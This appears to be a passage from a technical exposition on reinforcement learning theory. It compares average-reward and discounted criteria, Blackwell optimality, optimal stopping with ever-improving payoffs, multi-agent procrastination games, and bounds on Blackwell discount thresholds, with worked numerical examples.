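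In the long run the system spends a share p′/(p+p′) of its time in state 1, which is the gain of the early-paying policy. The late-paying policy has gain p/(p+p′). Tuynman and colleagues prove two things about this family:

- If p is below 1/N, the early-paying policy has the higher expected total for more than N steps.
- If p′ is below p(1−ε)/(1+ε), the early-paying policy has a gain more than ε below that of the late-paying one.

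Both conditions can hold at once for any N and any ε below 1. For example, suppose a step is a day and the system leaves state 1 about once a century and state 2 about once every thousand years. The gains are then 0.09 and 0.91. The expected totals are roughly as follows.

| Time | Early-paying policy | Late-paying policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3,470 | 180 |
| 100 years | 23,400 | 13,100 |
| 1,000 years | 63,300 | 301,700 |

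The policy with later rewards catches up after about 171 years, fairly close to the 222 years by which Boone's inequality guarantees it will be ahead. The gain-optimal policy is therefore clearly the wrong choice for a machine that will last twenty years.

Tuynman and colleagues use the family to show that an algorithm can keep its losses small for a very long time while following a policy with much lower gain, and that how long can't be predicted from the number of states and actions. Knowing the span would help, but they also prove that for any number of samples, there is a problem with three states, two actions and an optimal span of 1/2 in which finding a tight upper bound on that span takes more samples. The difficulty arises when two policies have almost the same gain but very different spans, so that a tiny error about the rewards changes which span is relevant.

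### When every state keeps coming back

The leaking machine's owner can delay the repair without lowering the gain because the agent leaves the leaking state for good after the repair. That state is transient under any policy that eventually repairs the machine. If all states are recurrent, meaning that the agent keeps returning to them, the agent also keeps repeating the wasted steps. A courier who earns 10 per round of ten steps has a gain of 1, but adding one pointless step to every round lowers the gain to 10/11.

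Boone gives the general version. If every policy keeps revisiting every state, then

gain of a policy = best gain − sum over states of (share of time spent there × shortfall of the action taken there).

An action's shortfall is how much worse it is than the best action available in that state, including its effect on what follows. When every state has a positive long-run share of the time, any action with a positive shortfall lowers the gain. With the leaking machine, a policy that repairs with probability one in a million has a shortfall in the leaking state, but its long-run share of time there is zero, so the shortfall doesn't lower the gain.

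Dewanto and Gallagher conclude from this kind of reasoning that gain optimality is equivalent to Blackwell optimality in such recurrent MDPs, so no finer criterion is needed. This is nearly right, but the equivalence fails if policies tie. Suppose an agent in state A can choose between two actions. "Go" earns 1 and leads to state B. "Half" earns 1/2 and leads to B with probability 1/2, otherwise staying in A. The only action in B loses 1/2 and returns the agent to A with probability 1/2.

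Both policies keep visiting both states and have gain 0, so they are equally good by average reward. But "go" has a higher discounted value than "half" at every γ. Starting from A, the values are 2/(2+γ) for "go" and 1/2 for "half". Starting from B, they are −1/(2+γ) and −1/2. Only "go" is Blackwell optimal, and its one-time advantage approaches 1/6 of a reward as γ approaches 1.

The statement becomes correct if there is only one gain-optimal policy, because a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists and must be gain-optimal. The statement also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. A courier with a clock can take a million pointless steps before it starts working properly and still have the best possible gain.

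### Making the task start again

One can try to make wasted time count by making the task recurrent. Dewanto and Gallagher replace the terminal state with a resetting state, where the only action earns 0 and returns the agent to the start of the task. The gain is then the expected reward per round divided by the expected number of steps per round, so both success and speed affect it.

They require that every policy is certain to finish eventually and that there is no real discounting within a round, such as an interest rate. Strictly speaking, the resulting problem is recurrent only if every policy also visits every state again and again. If the starting point is fixed, a policy may never reach some states, and its gain doesn't depend on what it would do there.

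The leaking machine breaks the condition about finishing. Treat the repair as the end of a round, after which the owner gets a new leaking machine. Waiting k steps and then repairing has gain

−(100 + 0.5k)/(k + 2).

Repairing at once gives −50 per step, waiting 1,000 steps gives about −0.6, and never repairing gives −0.5, so never repairing is best. The restart changes the task because the owner must now pay repeatedly for a repair that was originally permanent.

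Dewanto and Gallagher tested the restart on two tasks, comparing a learner that maximised average reward with restarts against one that maximised total reward without them. Both reached the same performance, but the learner with restarts got there faster. At least one of the tasks, navigation on a grid, could hardly have shown a difference in final performance, because both criteria favour the fewest moves. The move that reaches the goal earns +1 and every other move earns −1, so a policy that needs M moves on average has a total reward of 2 − M and a gain with restarts of −1 + 3/(M+1). Tuynman and colleagues describe a similar equivalence for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal with the lowest total penalty. If every step carries the same non-zero penalty, such a task is equivalent to an average-reward one in which the only reward is in the starting state.

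The two criteria differ when speed and reliability conflict. Counting step 0 and the reset, a round takes 12 steps with the quick method and 102 with the careful one. Their gains are 0.9/12 = 0.075 and 0.99/102 = 0.0097. With the restart, the quick method would remain gain-optimal even if it worked only 12% of the time, compared with 41% under discounting at γ = 0.99.

Rushing is reasonable for an agent that can fail and try again without doing harm, since it will collect more successes per hour, but not if each failure breaks something. The designer can correct for this by modelling the restart as taking as long as it really does. If clearing up after a failure takes an extra 1,000 steps, a round takes 112 steps on average with either method. The gains are then 0.0080 for the quick method and 0.0088 for the careful one, so the careful method is optimal.

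## When waiting always pays: procrastination and missing optima

Under the average-reward criterion, too many policies are often optimal, but in some problems none is. Suppose an agent can either wait or stop. Waiting gives no reward. Stopping is final, and an agent that stops after n waits receives a reward of n/(n+1) on every step from then on. This reward is 0 if the agent stops immediately, 1/2 if it stops after one wait, and 0.99 if it stops after 99 waits.

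Stopping after n waits gives a gain of n/(n+1), so waiting once more before stopping always gives a higher gain. But an agent that always waits once more never stops, and its gain is 0. Policies can have gains arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, because the resulting gain is an average of numbers below 1.

With discounting, there is a best time to stop. Stopping after n waits has the discounted value

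γ^n × n/(n+1) × 1/(1−γ).

The nth wait is worthwhile if γ × n/(n+1) is at least (n−1)/n. Multiplying both sides by n(n+1) gives γn² ≥ n² − 1, which means n ≤ 1/√(1−γ). The best n is therefore the largest integer no greater than 1/√(1−γ). If 1/√(1−γ) is an integer, stopping one step earlier is equally good.

| γ | Effective horizon | Best number of waits | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 5.47 |
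| 0.99 | 100 | 9 or 10 | 82.2 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 or 100 | 9,802 |

Stopping after n+1 waits is better than stopping after n whenever γ is above 1 − 1/(n+1)². The best number of waits is therefore roughly the square root of the effective horizon, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. No stopping time, fixed or random, stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. For each γ below 1 the optimal policy eventually stops, but as γ approaches 1 these policies approach the policy of never stopping, which earns nothing.

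Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) describes a similar problem, in which stopping after n waits gives a reward of n/(n+1) only once. Under discounting, the best stopping times are the same as above, because a recurring reward multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, 1/(1−γ). With a known deadline, they are very different. An agent with 9,999 steps to live should stop after 99 waits if the reward recurs at every step, but should wait until the last step if it comes only once. The later the deadline, the later the agent stops, and in the limit it never collects anything, which Hutter summarises as "Immortal agents are lazy".

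### Why this needs infinitely many states

The agent's payoff depends on how many times it has waited, so the state must include that number, which has no upper limit. If the payoff stopped improving after N waits, finitely many states would be enough, and waiting N times would be Blackwell optimal, with a discount factor threshold of 1 − 1/N². For N = 1,000, the threshold is 0.999999.

A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick a fixed action in each state, so at least one of them has the highest value. Under both discounting and average reward, policies that act at random or remember the past can't do better. With infinitely many states, there are infinitely many policies, and their values can approach a limit that none of them reaches. Hordijk (1973), in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*, credits Maitra with the first example of an infinite-state problem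 with no average-optimal policy. He also cites an example from Fisher and Ross in which the agent keeps returning to every state, as in the recurrent problems where average reward works well, yet no policy that picks a fixed action in each state is optimal.

An optimal policy can exist even with infinitely many states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives conditions under which one exists in any environment: finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, and discount weights with a finite sum. The ever-improving problem meets these conditions for every γ below 1. If rewards are unbounded, there may be no optimum even with discounting. For example, if stopping after n waits gave a reward of 2^n, then at γ = 0.9 each wait would multiply the discounted value by 1.8, so there would be no best time to stop.

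Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, explain the lack of an optimal policy by a jump in the gain. "Stop after n waits" approaches "never stop" as n grows, in the sense that the two policies agree in more and more states. But its gain approaches 1, while the gain of never stopping is 0. If the gain changes continuously as policies approach one another in this sense, an optimal policy exists. In one of their examples, an agent in state i can stay there at a cost of 1/i per step or move to state i+1 for free. Here too it is always better to move on, but doing so forever costs nothing, so it is optimal.

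They also discuss an example from Puterman's textbook with the same payoffs as the ever-improving problem, except that the agent can start climbing again after it stops. No policy that chooses a fixed action for each state is optimal. But an agent with memory can stay in state i for i steps and then move up, which gives the rewards 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on. The zeros become ever rarer, and the gain is 1, the highest possible. The ever-improving problem therefore lacks an average-optimal policy both because its payoffs keep rising and because stopping is final.

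A problem with finitely many states can also effectively have infinitely many if the agent can't observe them. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille give an example with two states, "unfinished" and "finished", where the agent can't see which one it is in. Working gives no reward and, if the job is unfinished, finishes it with probability 1/2. Collecting gives a reward of 1 if the job is finished and 0 otherwise, but the agent doesn't see the reward. After k steps of work, the job is unfinished with probability 1/2^k. The agent has to base its choice on this probability, which can take infinitely many values.

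No policy is Blackwell optimal in this problem. If the agent works k times and then collects forever, one more step of work would raise its chance of success at every later step. If it works forever, it gets nothing. If it collects and then works, swapping those two steps is better once γ is close enough to 1. The optimal delays are shorter than in the ever-improving problem because each step of work halves the chance of failure. At γ = 0.99 the agent should work 6 times before collecting, and at γ = 0.9999 it should work 13 times.

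A finite MDP is guaranteed to have an optimal policy only if the criterion is reasonable. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result by Neyman about criteria that give no weight to any single step. Suppose such a criterion ranks one reward stream at least as high as another whenever the first stream's running total is at least as large at every step. Then any Blackwell-optimal policy in a finite MDP is also optimal under that criterion.

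Without that condition, there may be no best policy even with three states. In their example, the agent chooses every two steps between the rewards 1, 0 and the rewards 0, 1. The criterion gives half its weight to the odd steps. It concentrates the other half on the even steps so that the set of multiples of 2, the set of multiples of 4, the set of multiples of 8 and so on each receive all of it. The agent can earn this second half by choosing 0, 1 very rarely, and it loses less on the odd steps the more rarely it does so. Choosing 0, 1 once in every 2^(n−1) pairs gives a value of 1 − 1/2^n, but never choosing it gives only 1/2, so again there is no best policy.

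### When a Blackwell-optimal policy has the wrong average

In finite MDPs, every Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal for average reward, but this can fail when there are infinitely many states. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives a counterexample with countably many states, bounded rewards and finitely many actions in each state.

A reward sequence in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, by Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, is an example of this. The reward is 0 from step k! to step 2k! − 1, for every k, and 1 at all other steps. The blocks of zeros include steps 120 to 239, 720 to 1,439 and 5,040 to 10,079. In the long run, the running average falls to about 1/2 by the end of each block and climbs back to nearly 1 before the next. Because the average never settles, the gain doesn't exist as a simple limit. A common convention is to use the lower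 limit, which is 1/2.

The discounted value is less sensitive to these swings. A block of zeros from step m to step 2m − 1 covers a share γ^m − γ^(2m) of the total discount weight. With x = γ^m, this share is x − x², which is at most 1/4. The other blocks of zeros are so much earlier or later that they hardly matter when γ is close to 1. The discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ is a weighted average of the rewards, so its lower limit as γ approaches 1 is 3/4.

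Suppose an agent chooses once between this sequence and a steady reward of 0.6 per step. The sequence has the higher discounted value for every γ close enough to 1, so choosing it is Blackwell optimal. But the lower limit of the average reward is 0.5 for the sequence and 0.6 for the steady reward, so that criterion favours the steady reward. The sequence is the better choice if the agent has the same small chance of being switched off at every step, and the steady reward is better if its owner may stop it at the worst possible moment.

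Bishop and colleagues note that such swings can't persist in a finite MDP if the policy depends only on the current state, because the running average then always converges. In *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, Flynn (1976) found fairly weak conditions under which Blackwell optimality implies average optimality even with countably many states.

### What makes an agent put things off

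An optimal agent can also put things off in a finite MDP, but not for the same reason. Take an act that an agent can do once, at any time, and suppose nothing changes while it waits. Waiting pays w per step, so waiting forever is worth W = w/(1−γ). Let G be the discounted value of acting, counted from the step at which the agent acts. Acting after k waits is then worth

W + γ^k × (G − W).

The formula for the leaking machine is a special case, and the sign of the bracket again determines whether the agent should act. Since γ^k only shrinks as the delay grows, an agent with a constant γ does such an act immediately if G is above W and never if G is below W. If the two are equal, the timing doesn't matter. If waiting for a while and then acting is strictly better, some part of this description must be false.

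In the ever-improving problem, the claim that nothing changes is the false one, because G rises with every wait. Improving payoffs give an agent a real reason to wait, and so does the value an undiscounted agent may find in keeping its options open, which counts as one such improvement. The owner of the leaking machine who maximises average reward has no such reason and delays only because of ties in average reward, so a finer criterion would remove the delay without changing the rewards.

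Discounting an unavoidable loss causes a third sort of delay. Suppose an agent has to pay a bill of 100 within the next 1,000 steps, with no interest. At γ = 0.99, paying now costs 100, while paying at the deadline counts as a loss of 0.004. Raising γ doesn't help, because the value of paying after k steps, −100γ^k, rises with k for every γ between 0 and 1. The Blackwell-optimal policy therefore also pays at the last moment, and if there is no deadline, the agent never pays. To get the agent to pay promptly, the designer has to change the rewards. If the bill grows faster than the interest rate that corresponds to γ, the agent pays at once. Under Blackwell optimality, any fixed positive interest rate is enough.

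An agent can also delay forever because it keeps revising its plan. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) consider an agent that can collect a single payoff, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, and that cares only about the current step and the next. At the first step it plans to wait once and take the 2/3. At the second step it also takes the 3/4 into account, so it plans to wait once more. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a constant γ would make one plan and carry it out. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this failure is rare in practice, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

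### Waiting for someone else to do it

A group of agents can delay a job that each of them would do promptly alone. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It’s Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study labour games, in which a group has to complete U units of work within T steps. An agent incurs a penalty for each unit it completes, and every agent incurs a larger penalty if the group misses the deadline. An agent's capacity is the most work it would do to avoid failure, which equals its penalty for failure divided by its penalty for one unit of work.

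An agent that knows it is alone doesn't care when it works, as long as it finishes in time. If others might help, waiting gives them a chance to do some of the work first. Schiavone and colleagues conclude that an agent able to do all U units of a job will start only when U steps remain. If two such agents have five units to complete in 20 steps, then under their rules both idle for 15 steps and then each does one unit, which shows the other that it is willing to work. They idle for two more steps and finish the job together in the last two. Agents that can do fewer than U units never start, because they would risk working for nothing.

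In an experiment with four learning agents, two of which had enough capacity for the whole job, the group soon learned to finish at the last possible step. The two capable agents each did about half the work, and the others did very little. When the researchers cut the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90%, the weaker agents contributed more. This remedy affects the division of work more than its timing. Even in the paper's theoretical account of it, the group still finishes at the last step.

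Schiavone and colleagues add that without a hard deadline the agents would procrastinate forever. This is true in their game, mostly because the penalty for failure arrives only at the deadline. Without one, an agent that never works never incurs the penalty, so even a single agent would leave the job undone.

Charging the agents for every step of delay makes the wait finite, but it doesn't remove it. Suppose that either of two agents can do a job at a cost of 100, and each loses 0.5 per step until one of them does it. With no discounting, an agent on its own would do the job immediately. With two agents, there is an equilibrium in which each does the job with the same probability q at every step. Acting costs 100. Waiting costs nothing if the other agent acts, and otherwise costs 0.5 and leaves the agent where it was. The two options are equally good when

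100 = (1−q) × (0.5 + 100),

so q is about 0.005, and the job remains undone for about 100 steps on average. Each agent expects to lose 100 in total, exactly as much as it would alone, so neither gains anything from having a partner. (There are also equilibria in which one agent acts immediately and the other never does, but then something has to determine which agent is which.)

### Acting without an optimum

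If no policy is optimal, we can accept one that is nearly optimal. In the ever-improving problem, stopping after 99 waits has a gain within 0.01 of the limit, and stopping after 999 waits has a gain within 0.001. Somebody has to choose the tolerance, and each tenfold reduction makes the agent wait about ten times as long. The agent's expected lifetime is a useful guide to that choice. An agent that waits 999 times catches up in total reward with one that waits 99 times only after about 100,000 steps, so the extra waiting is pointless for an agent that will not run that long.

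Rosenberg and colleagues prove that problems with hidden states, such as the job that may or may not be finished, always have near-optimal policies if they have finitely many states, actions and signals. For any tolerance, there is a single policy whose average reward per step is within that tolerance of the best, both with discounting for every γ close enough to 1 and without discounting for every long enough deadline.

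In this example, a single policy works for every tolerance. The agent keeps working forever, but only at increasingly rare steps, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and collects at all the others. Its doubt that the job is finished and the share of time it spends working both shrink to zero. The agent can also choose at random when to work. When the probability that the job is unfinished is about 1/n, it works with probability 1/n and otherwise collects. This random policy doesn't need to track the step number, because it depends only on the agent's current belief.

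Randomised stopping is less useful when stopping is final. Suppose an agent in the ever-improving problem stops with probability 0.01 at each step. It waits 99 times on average, but its gain is only about 0.953, compared with 0.99 for an agent that counts to 99. This is because stopping some number of steps before the average loses more than stopping the same number after it gains. Randomising ensures that an agent that can't count its waits will eventually stop, but the problem still has no optimum.

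Hutter studies a different response, in which the agent's horizon grows with its age. One way to do this is to weight the reward at step k of the agent's life by 1/(k(k+1)). The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and half of that falls within the next k steps, so an agent of age k looks about k steps ahead. Unlike choosing γ, this doesn't require fixing a time scale in advance. Hutter suggests that a person aged k years likewise seldom plans more than about k years ahead.

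Under this schedule, an agent that meets the ever-improving problem at step k and stops after n waits gets the value

n/(n+1) × 1/(k+n),

which is highest when n is close to √k. An agent that meets the problem at step 1 waits once. One that meets it at step 10,000 waits 100 times, which is also optimal at γ = 0.9999. There is a best stopping time at every age, although an older agent is pickier than a younger one.

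The agent also sticks to its plan, because the weights belong to fixed dates. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment only if its later weights are proportional to its original ones. Simply raising γ as the agent gets older breaks this rule. Suppose the agent replans after n waits with γ = 1 − 1/(n+2)². One more wait is worthwhile whenever γ is above 1 − 1/(n+1)², which it always is, so this agent waits forever.

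A growing horizon also has a drawback, because the now-or-never result no longer holds. With Hutter's weights, an agent that finds the leaking machine at step 1 of its life lets it leak for about 400 steps before repairing it, even though the leak and the price of the repair stay the same.

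## How Blackwell optimality breaks the ties, and what it costs to reach

Every finite MDP has a policy with the best possible gain, but often many policies tie for it, whether they repair the machine at once or after a million steps. A discount factor just below 1 can separate these policies, because the discounted value still includes finite losses that vanish from the long-run average. Expanding the value around γ = 1 shows which terms contain these losses.

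### Gain first, then bias

For a policy that depends only on the current state, Dewanto and Gallagher write the discounted value as

V_γ(π, s) = g(π, s)/(1−γ) + h(π, s) + a remainder,

where g is the gain, h is the bias and the remainder goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term is what a steady income of g per step would be worth. The second is the total by which the policy's actual rewards exceed or fall short of that income. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit and the second stays fixed, so a higher gain eventually wins however bad the bias is. If two policies have the same gain, their first terms cancel and the bias decides.

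Waiting k steps and then repairing the leaking machine has gain 0, so its bias is its total reward, −100 − 0.5k, which is highest at k = 0. Waiting a million steps gives a bias of −500,100, and repairing with probability one in a million at each step gives −500,099.5. Immediate repair therefore has the highest bias among the policies with the best gain. Never repairing has a higher bias, 0, because its reward at every step equals its gain of −0.5. But gain is compared before bias, so its lower gain rules it out.

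Bias also handles the cases where simpler rules failed. Adding 1 to the owner's reward at every step doesn't change any bias. In Jonsson's shuttling example, both reward streams have a gain of 1. After subtracting this gain at each step, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and c − 1, c, c − 1, c and so on for the rewards c, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Neither sequence of totals converges, so the bias is defined as their long-run average, which is 1/2 for the first stream and c − 1/2 for the second. The first has the better bias if c is below 1, and the second if c is above 1. At c = 1 they tie on both gain and bias, but only the first is Blackwell optimal, so the difference between them must be in the remainder.

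### A tie that survives gain and bias

Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate such a tie with three states. In the first state an agent takes either a blue or a red action, and both routes end in a final state where every reward is 0. Both policies have gain 0 and a total reward of 2, so their biases are equal too. This would happen if, for example, blue earns 2 at once and goes straight to the final state, while red earns 1, passes through the middle state and earns another 1 there. Blue's discounted value is then 2 and red's is 1 + γ. Blue is better by 1−γ at every discount factor below 1, so only blue is Blackwell optimal, and the threshold is 0.

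To see this difference in the expansion, it helps to use the interest rate that corresponds to γ, which is ρ = (1−γ)/γ. When ρ is small enough,

γV_γ = g/ρ + h + h₁ρ + h₂ρ² + h₃ρ³ + …

Boone and Tuynman define each coefficient after the bias from the one before it. To get h₁, replace the reward in each state by −h for that state and compute the bias again. To get h₂, do the same with −h₁, and so on. For a task that ends, this works out to

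h₁ = −(r₀ + 2r₁ + 3r₂ + …),

in expectation. Blue has h₁ = −2 and red has h₁ = −3, so blue wins.

This coefficient is higher when good rewards come early and losses come late. So a Blackwell-optimal agent heads straight for the goal in a navigation task where the only reward is at the goal, and it pays an interest-free bill at the last moment.

The operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned the expansion into a ladder of criteria in 1969. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every rival π and every state s, the limit of

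(V_γ(π*, s) − V_γ(π, s)) / (1−γ)^n

as γ approaches 1 is at least 0. The ladder starts at n = −1, where the formula multiplies the difference by 1−γ and only the gain survives. At n = 0 the bias counts as well, and at n = 1 so does h₁. Allamigeon and colleagues restate the criterion as a comparison of coefficients in dictionary order, in which the first coefficient that differs decides. Each rung therefore keeps some or all of the policies from the rung below and never adds any.

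In an MDP with N states, the ladder reaches Blackwell optimality by n = N−2 at the latest, because the values are ratios of polynomials of limited degree. If two policies differ in only one state, their values in that state differ by a positive factor times a polynomial in ρ of degree at most N−1. Once enough of the polynomial's first coefficients are 0, all of them are, and the policies tie at every discount factor. The leaking machine has two states, so bias is its last rung. The red and blue example has three and needs the next rung. If no move involves chance, the ladder can be much shorter. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that if the rewards are also whole numbers no larger than W in size, a number of rungs proportional to √(N(1 + log W)) is enough. With infinitely many states, the degree has no limit, and a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist.

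The higher rungs can settle ties that few people would care about. Suppose one option pays 1 now and 1 two steps later, and another pays 2 one step from now. The totals are equal, and h₁ is −4 for both. The discounted values are 1 + γ² and 2γ. The first is larger by (1−γ)², so only the split payment is Blackwell optimal. At γ = 0.99 its advantage is 0.0001, and an agent without a real discount has no obvious reason to prefer it.

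### How close to 1 is close enough?

Above the Blackwell threshold, every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, so an engineer who knows the threshold can ignore the ladder and solve an ordinary discounted problem with any γ above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this threshold is easy to confuse with the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal.

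In their example with the 6 and the −8, taking the immediate 1 is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards. But the third action, which gives nothing now, then 8/3 and then −16/9, is also worth exactly 1 at γ = 3/4. A program that solves the problem at 3/4 may therefore return the third action, even though it is worse than the immediate 1 at every other discount factor. This makes the threshold 3/4 rather than 1/2.

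The threshold is always a root of one of the polynomials that compare policies, so a limit on how close such roots can come to γ = 1 also limits the threshold. For the leaking machine, double the rewards to make them whole numbers, so that the leak costs 1 per step and the repair costs 200. In terms of ρ, γV_γ is −1/ρ for never repairing and −200/(1+ρ) for repairing now. Repairing is better when

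1 − 199ρ > 0,

and the root, ρ = 1/199, corresponds to the familiar γ = 0.995. A polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't have a positive root very close to 0 unless some coefficient is very large. More precisely, by a bound of Cauchy's, a positive root is at least 1/(2H), where H is the size of the largest coefficient. Here that guarantees a ρ of at least 1/398.

Grand-Clément and Petrik used an argument of this kind to derive a bound that needs no assumption about how the states connect. Suppose an MDP has N states, all its rewards and probabilities are fractions with denominator m, and no reward has a numerator larger than r in size. The threshold is then below

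1 − 1/(2K^(K/2+2) (L+1)^K), where K = 2N−1 and L = 2N × r × m^(2N) × 4^N.

Allamigeon and colleagues have since published a much sharper bound. They compare only pairs of policies that differ in a single state, and they work with ρ instead of γ. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials, from 2N−1 to N−1, and shrinks the coefficients. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size and the probabilities have the common denominator M, the interest rate at the threshold is at least

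1/(4W × M^(N−1) × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (N+1)/2 items, rounded down, from N+1.

They also give a family of MDPs that shows how much of this is unavoidable. In terms of rewards, an agent at the bottom of a chain gets 0 for staying there and a negative reward for each attempt to climb. Each step up succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it gets a reward of 1 per step for ever. With ten states, M = 10 and a reward of −1 per attempt, a climb succeeds about once in a billion attempts. The agent should therefore start climbing only if it values the permanent reward at the top at about a billion or more.

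The table compares the effective horizon at the true threshold with the horizons that the two bounds guarantee to be long enough.

| Problem | True threshold | Bound of Allamigeon and colleagues | Bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking machine, 2 states | 200 steps | 2,401 steps | about 2 × 10^14 steps |
| Chain, 10 states | about 10^9 steps | about 1.8 × 10^12 steps | about 10^534 steps |

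The newer bound is within a factor of about 2,000 of the true value for the chain, and the older one is much looser. Even an exact bound would leave the designer with a horizon of about a billion steps, because ten states and rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are enough to put the threshold at about 0.999999999. No bound can depend on the number of states alone, since the leaking machine has only two states and its threshold approaches 1 as the leak gets smaller.

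The chain is hard because its moves depend on chance. In deterministic MDPs, the horizon guaranteed to suffice grows more slowly with the number of states, although some of these MDPs still need a horizon that grows faster than any power of N. Allamigeon and colleagues leave a gap between the best guarantee for deterministic MDPs and the worst known example.

For deterministic MDPs, they also bound the discount factor needed to satisfy each successive optimality criterion. With 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, a horizon of about 670,000 steps guarantees the best gain. Guaranteeing the best bias as well takes about 16 million steps, and the next criterion takes about 317 million. A particular MDP may need far fewer, but judging by these bounds, the required horizon can rise quickly as the ties to be broken become finer.

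### Measured thresholds and rounding errors

Measured thresholds can be much lower. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, with many discount factors on a navigation task called GridNav-25, which by their definition is a 25-by-25 grid. The agent restarts after each trip, so the aim is the best gain. They put the critical discount factor at about 0.83, an effective horizon of only six steps. Their definition gives the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, which can be lower than the threshold. Q-learning learned worse policies with lower discount factors and learned more slowly with higher ones, so a value near 0.83 gave a good policy sooner than a value near 1.

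That critical value doesn't carry over to other tasks. In three further families of problems, a queue, a chain and a grid that wraps round at its edges, Dewanto and Gallagher found that it changed in no simple way with the number of states or the size of a reward. An engineer who doesn't know the value has to guess, and a cautious guess, with γ close to 1, requires more computation or more samples. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the number of iterations needed to solve a known problem grows roughly like 1/(1−γ). For some methods that must learn an unknown problem from samples, the bound on the number of samples needed grows like 1/(1−γ)³. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that bound by about a thousand.

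A guessed γ can also be too close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a computer may then return a policy that is optimal only for gain or bias, because rounding wipes out the smaller terms. If the red and blue policies both earned an extra reward of 1 per step for ever, each value would be about 100 million at γ = 0.99999999. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.000000015 apart, but blue leads by only 0.00000001, so the two values may round to the same number. In practice, γ has to lie above the threshold and below some limit that depends on the software. If the threshold is extremely close to 1, there may be no usable value in between.

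Exact arithmetic avoids the rounding. A discount factor with 534 nines is a long number but not an impossible one, and Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming can solve the resulting discounted problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP's description. One can also drop γ and solve for the gain, the bias and the later coefficients in turn. The equations for the first three are

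g = Pg, h = r − g + Ph, h₁ = −h + Ph₁,

where r lists the policy's expected reward in each state and P holds its transition probabilities. Veinott's own algorithm improves a policy with equations of this kind. When Grand-Clément and Petrik wrote in 2023, they knew of no public implementation of either existing method for computing Blackwell-optimal policies directly.

### When a learner can know that it has finished

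All these methods assume a known MDP. A learner that has to estimate the MDP from noisy rewards faces a further problem, because it can't confirm a tie from its estimates.

Boone and Tuynman show this with a two-state example that has one unknown number, θ. Staying in state 1 earns 2 per step on average, and staying in state 2 earns 2 + θ. Moving from state 2 to state 1 earns 3, and moving back earns 0. If θ is above 0, however small, the agent should settle in state 2. Otherwise it should settle in state 1. At θ = 0 the two plans have the same gain, but settling in state 1 has the higher bias, by 2 when starting in state 1 and by 1 when starting in state 2.

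Each θ therefore has only one bias-optimal policy. But if θ is 0, no finite amount of data can rule out that it is slightly positive, in which case the other policy would be right. Estimating the MDP and then looking up its Blackwell threshold doesn't help either, because the threshold is 0 when θ is 0 but about 0.9995 when θ is 0.001. It gets even closer to 1 as θ shrinks toward 0.

A learner can still find the right policy in the long run. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero for every rung of the ladder. It tries actions at random, estimates the MDP, and treats actions as tied if they differ by less than t^(−1/4) after t steps. It then compares the tied actions on the next term of the expansion. The tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Because it shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors, the algorithm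 continues to recognise true ties and eventually detects any real difference.

It is harder for the learner to know when to stop and declare a policy optimal with at most a chosen probability of error. Boone and Tuynman prove that it can be sure of stopping in finite time only if the MDP has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. Roughly, a policy is Bellman optimal if no change of action in any state looks better when judged by the policy's own gain and bias.

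Bellman optimality is a weaker condition than having the best bias. At θ = 0, the plan to leave state 1 and settle in state 2 satisfies it. Staying in state 1 for one more step earns 2, which equals the gain, and the agent then takes the same loss when it leaves. No one-step change improves the plan, although never leaving would be better. Both plans are therefore Bellman optimal, and the learner can never stop.

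The proof relies on small changes to the MDP. If two policies are Bellman optimal, each of them is the only policy with the best gain in some MDP arbitrarily close to the true one, and finite data can't rule out these nearby MDPs. If there is only one Bellman-optimal policy, it stays the only one throughout some region around the true MDP, and the learner can stop once its margin of error fits inside that region. The region is smaller if the second-best action is nearly as good, or if the policy takes a long time to return to its usual states. If the region is half as wide, the learner needs roughly four times as many tries of every action.

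More surprisingly, the condition is the same for every rung, so a learner seeking only the best gain can stop on exactly the same MDPs as one seeking a Blackwell-optimal policy. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of the leaking machine, because a learner that has repaired it can never observe the leak again. The theorem also covers only exact optimality. Boone and Tuynman think it more promising to ask for a nearly optimal policy, and in the two-state problem a learner that accepted losing a millionth of a reward per step could stop.

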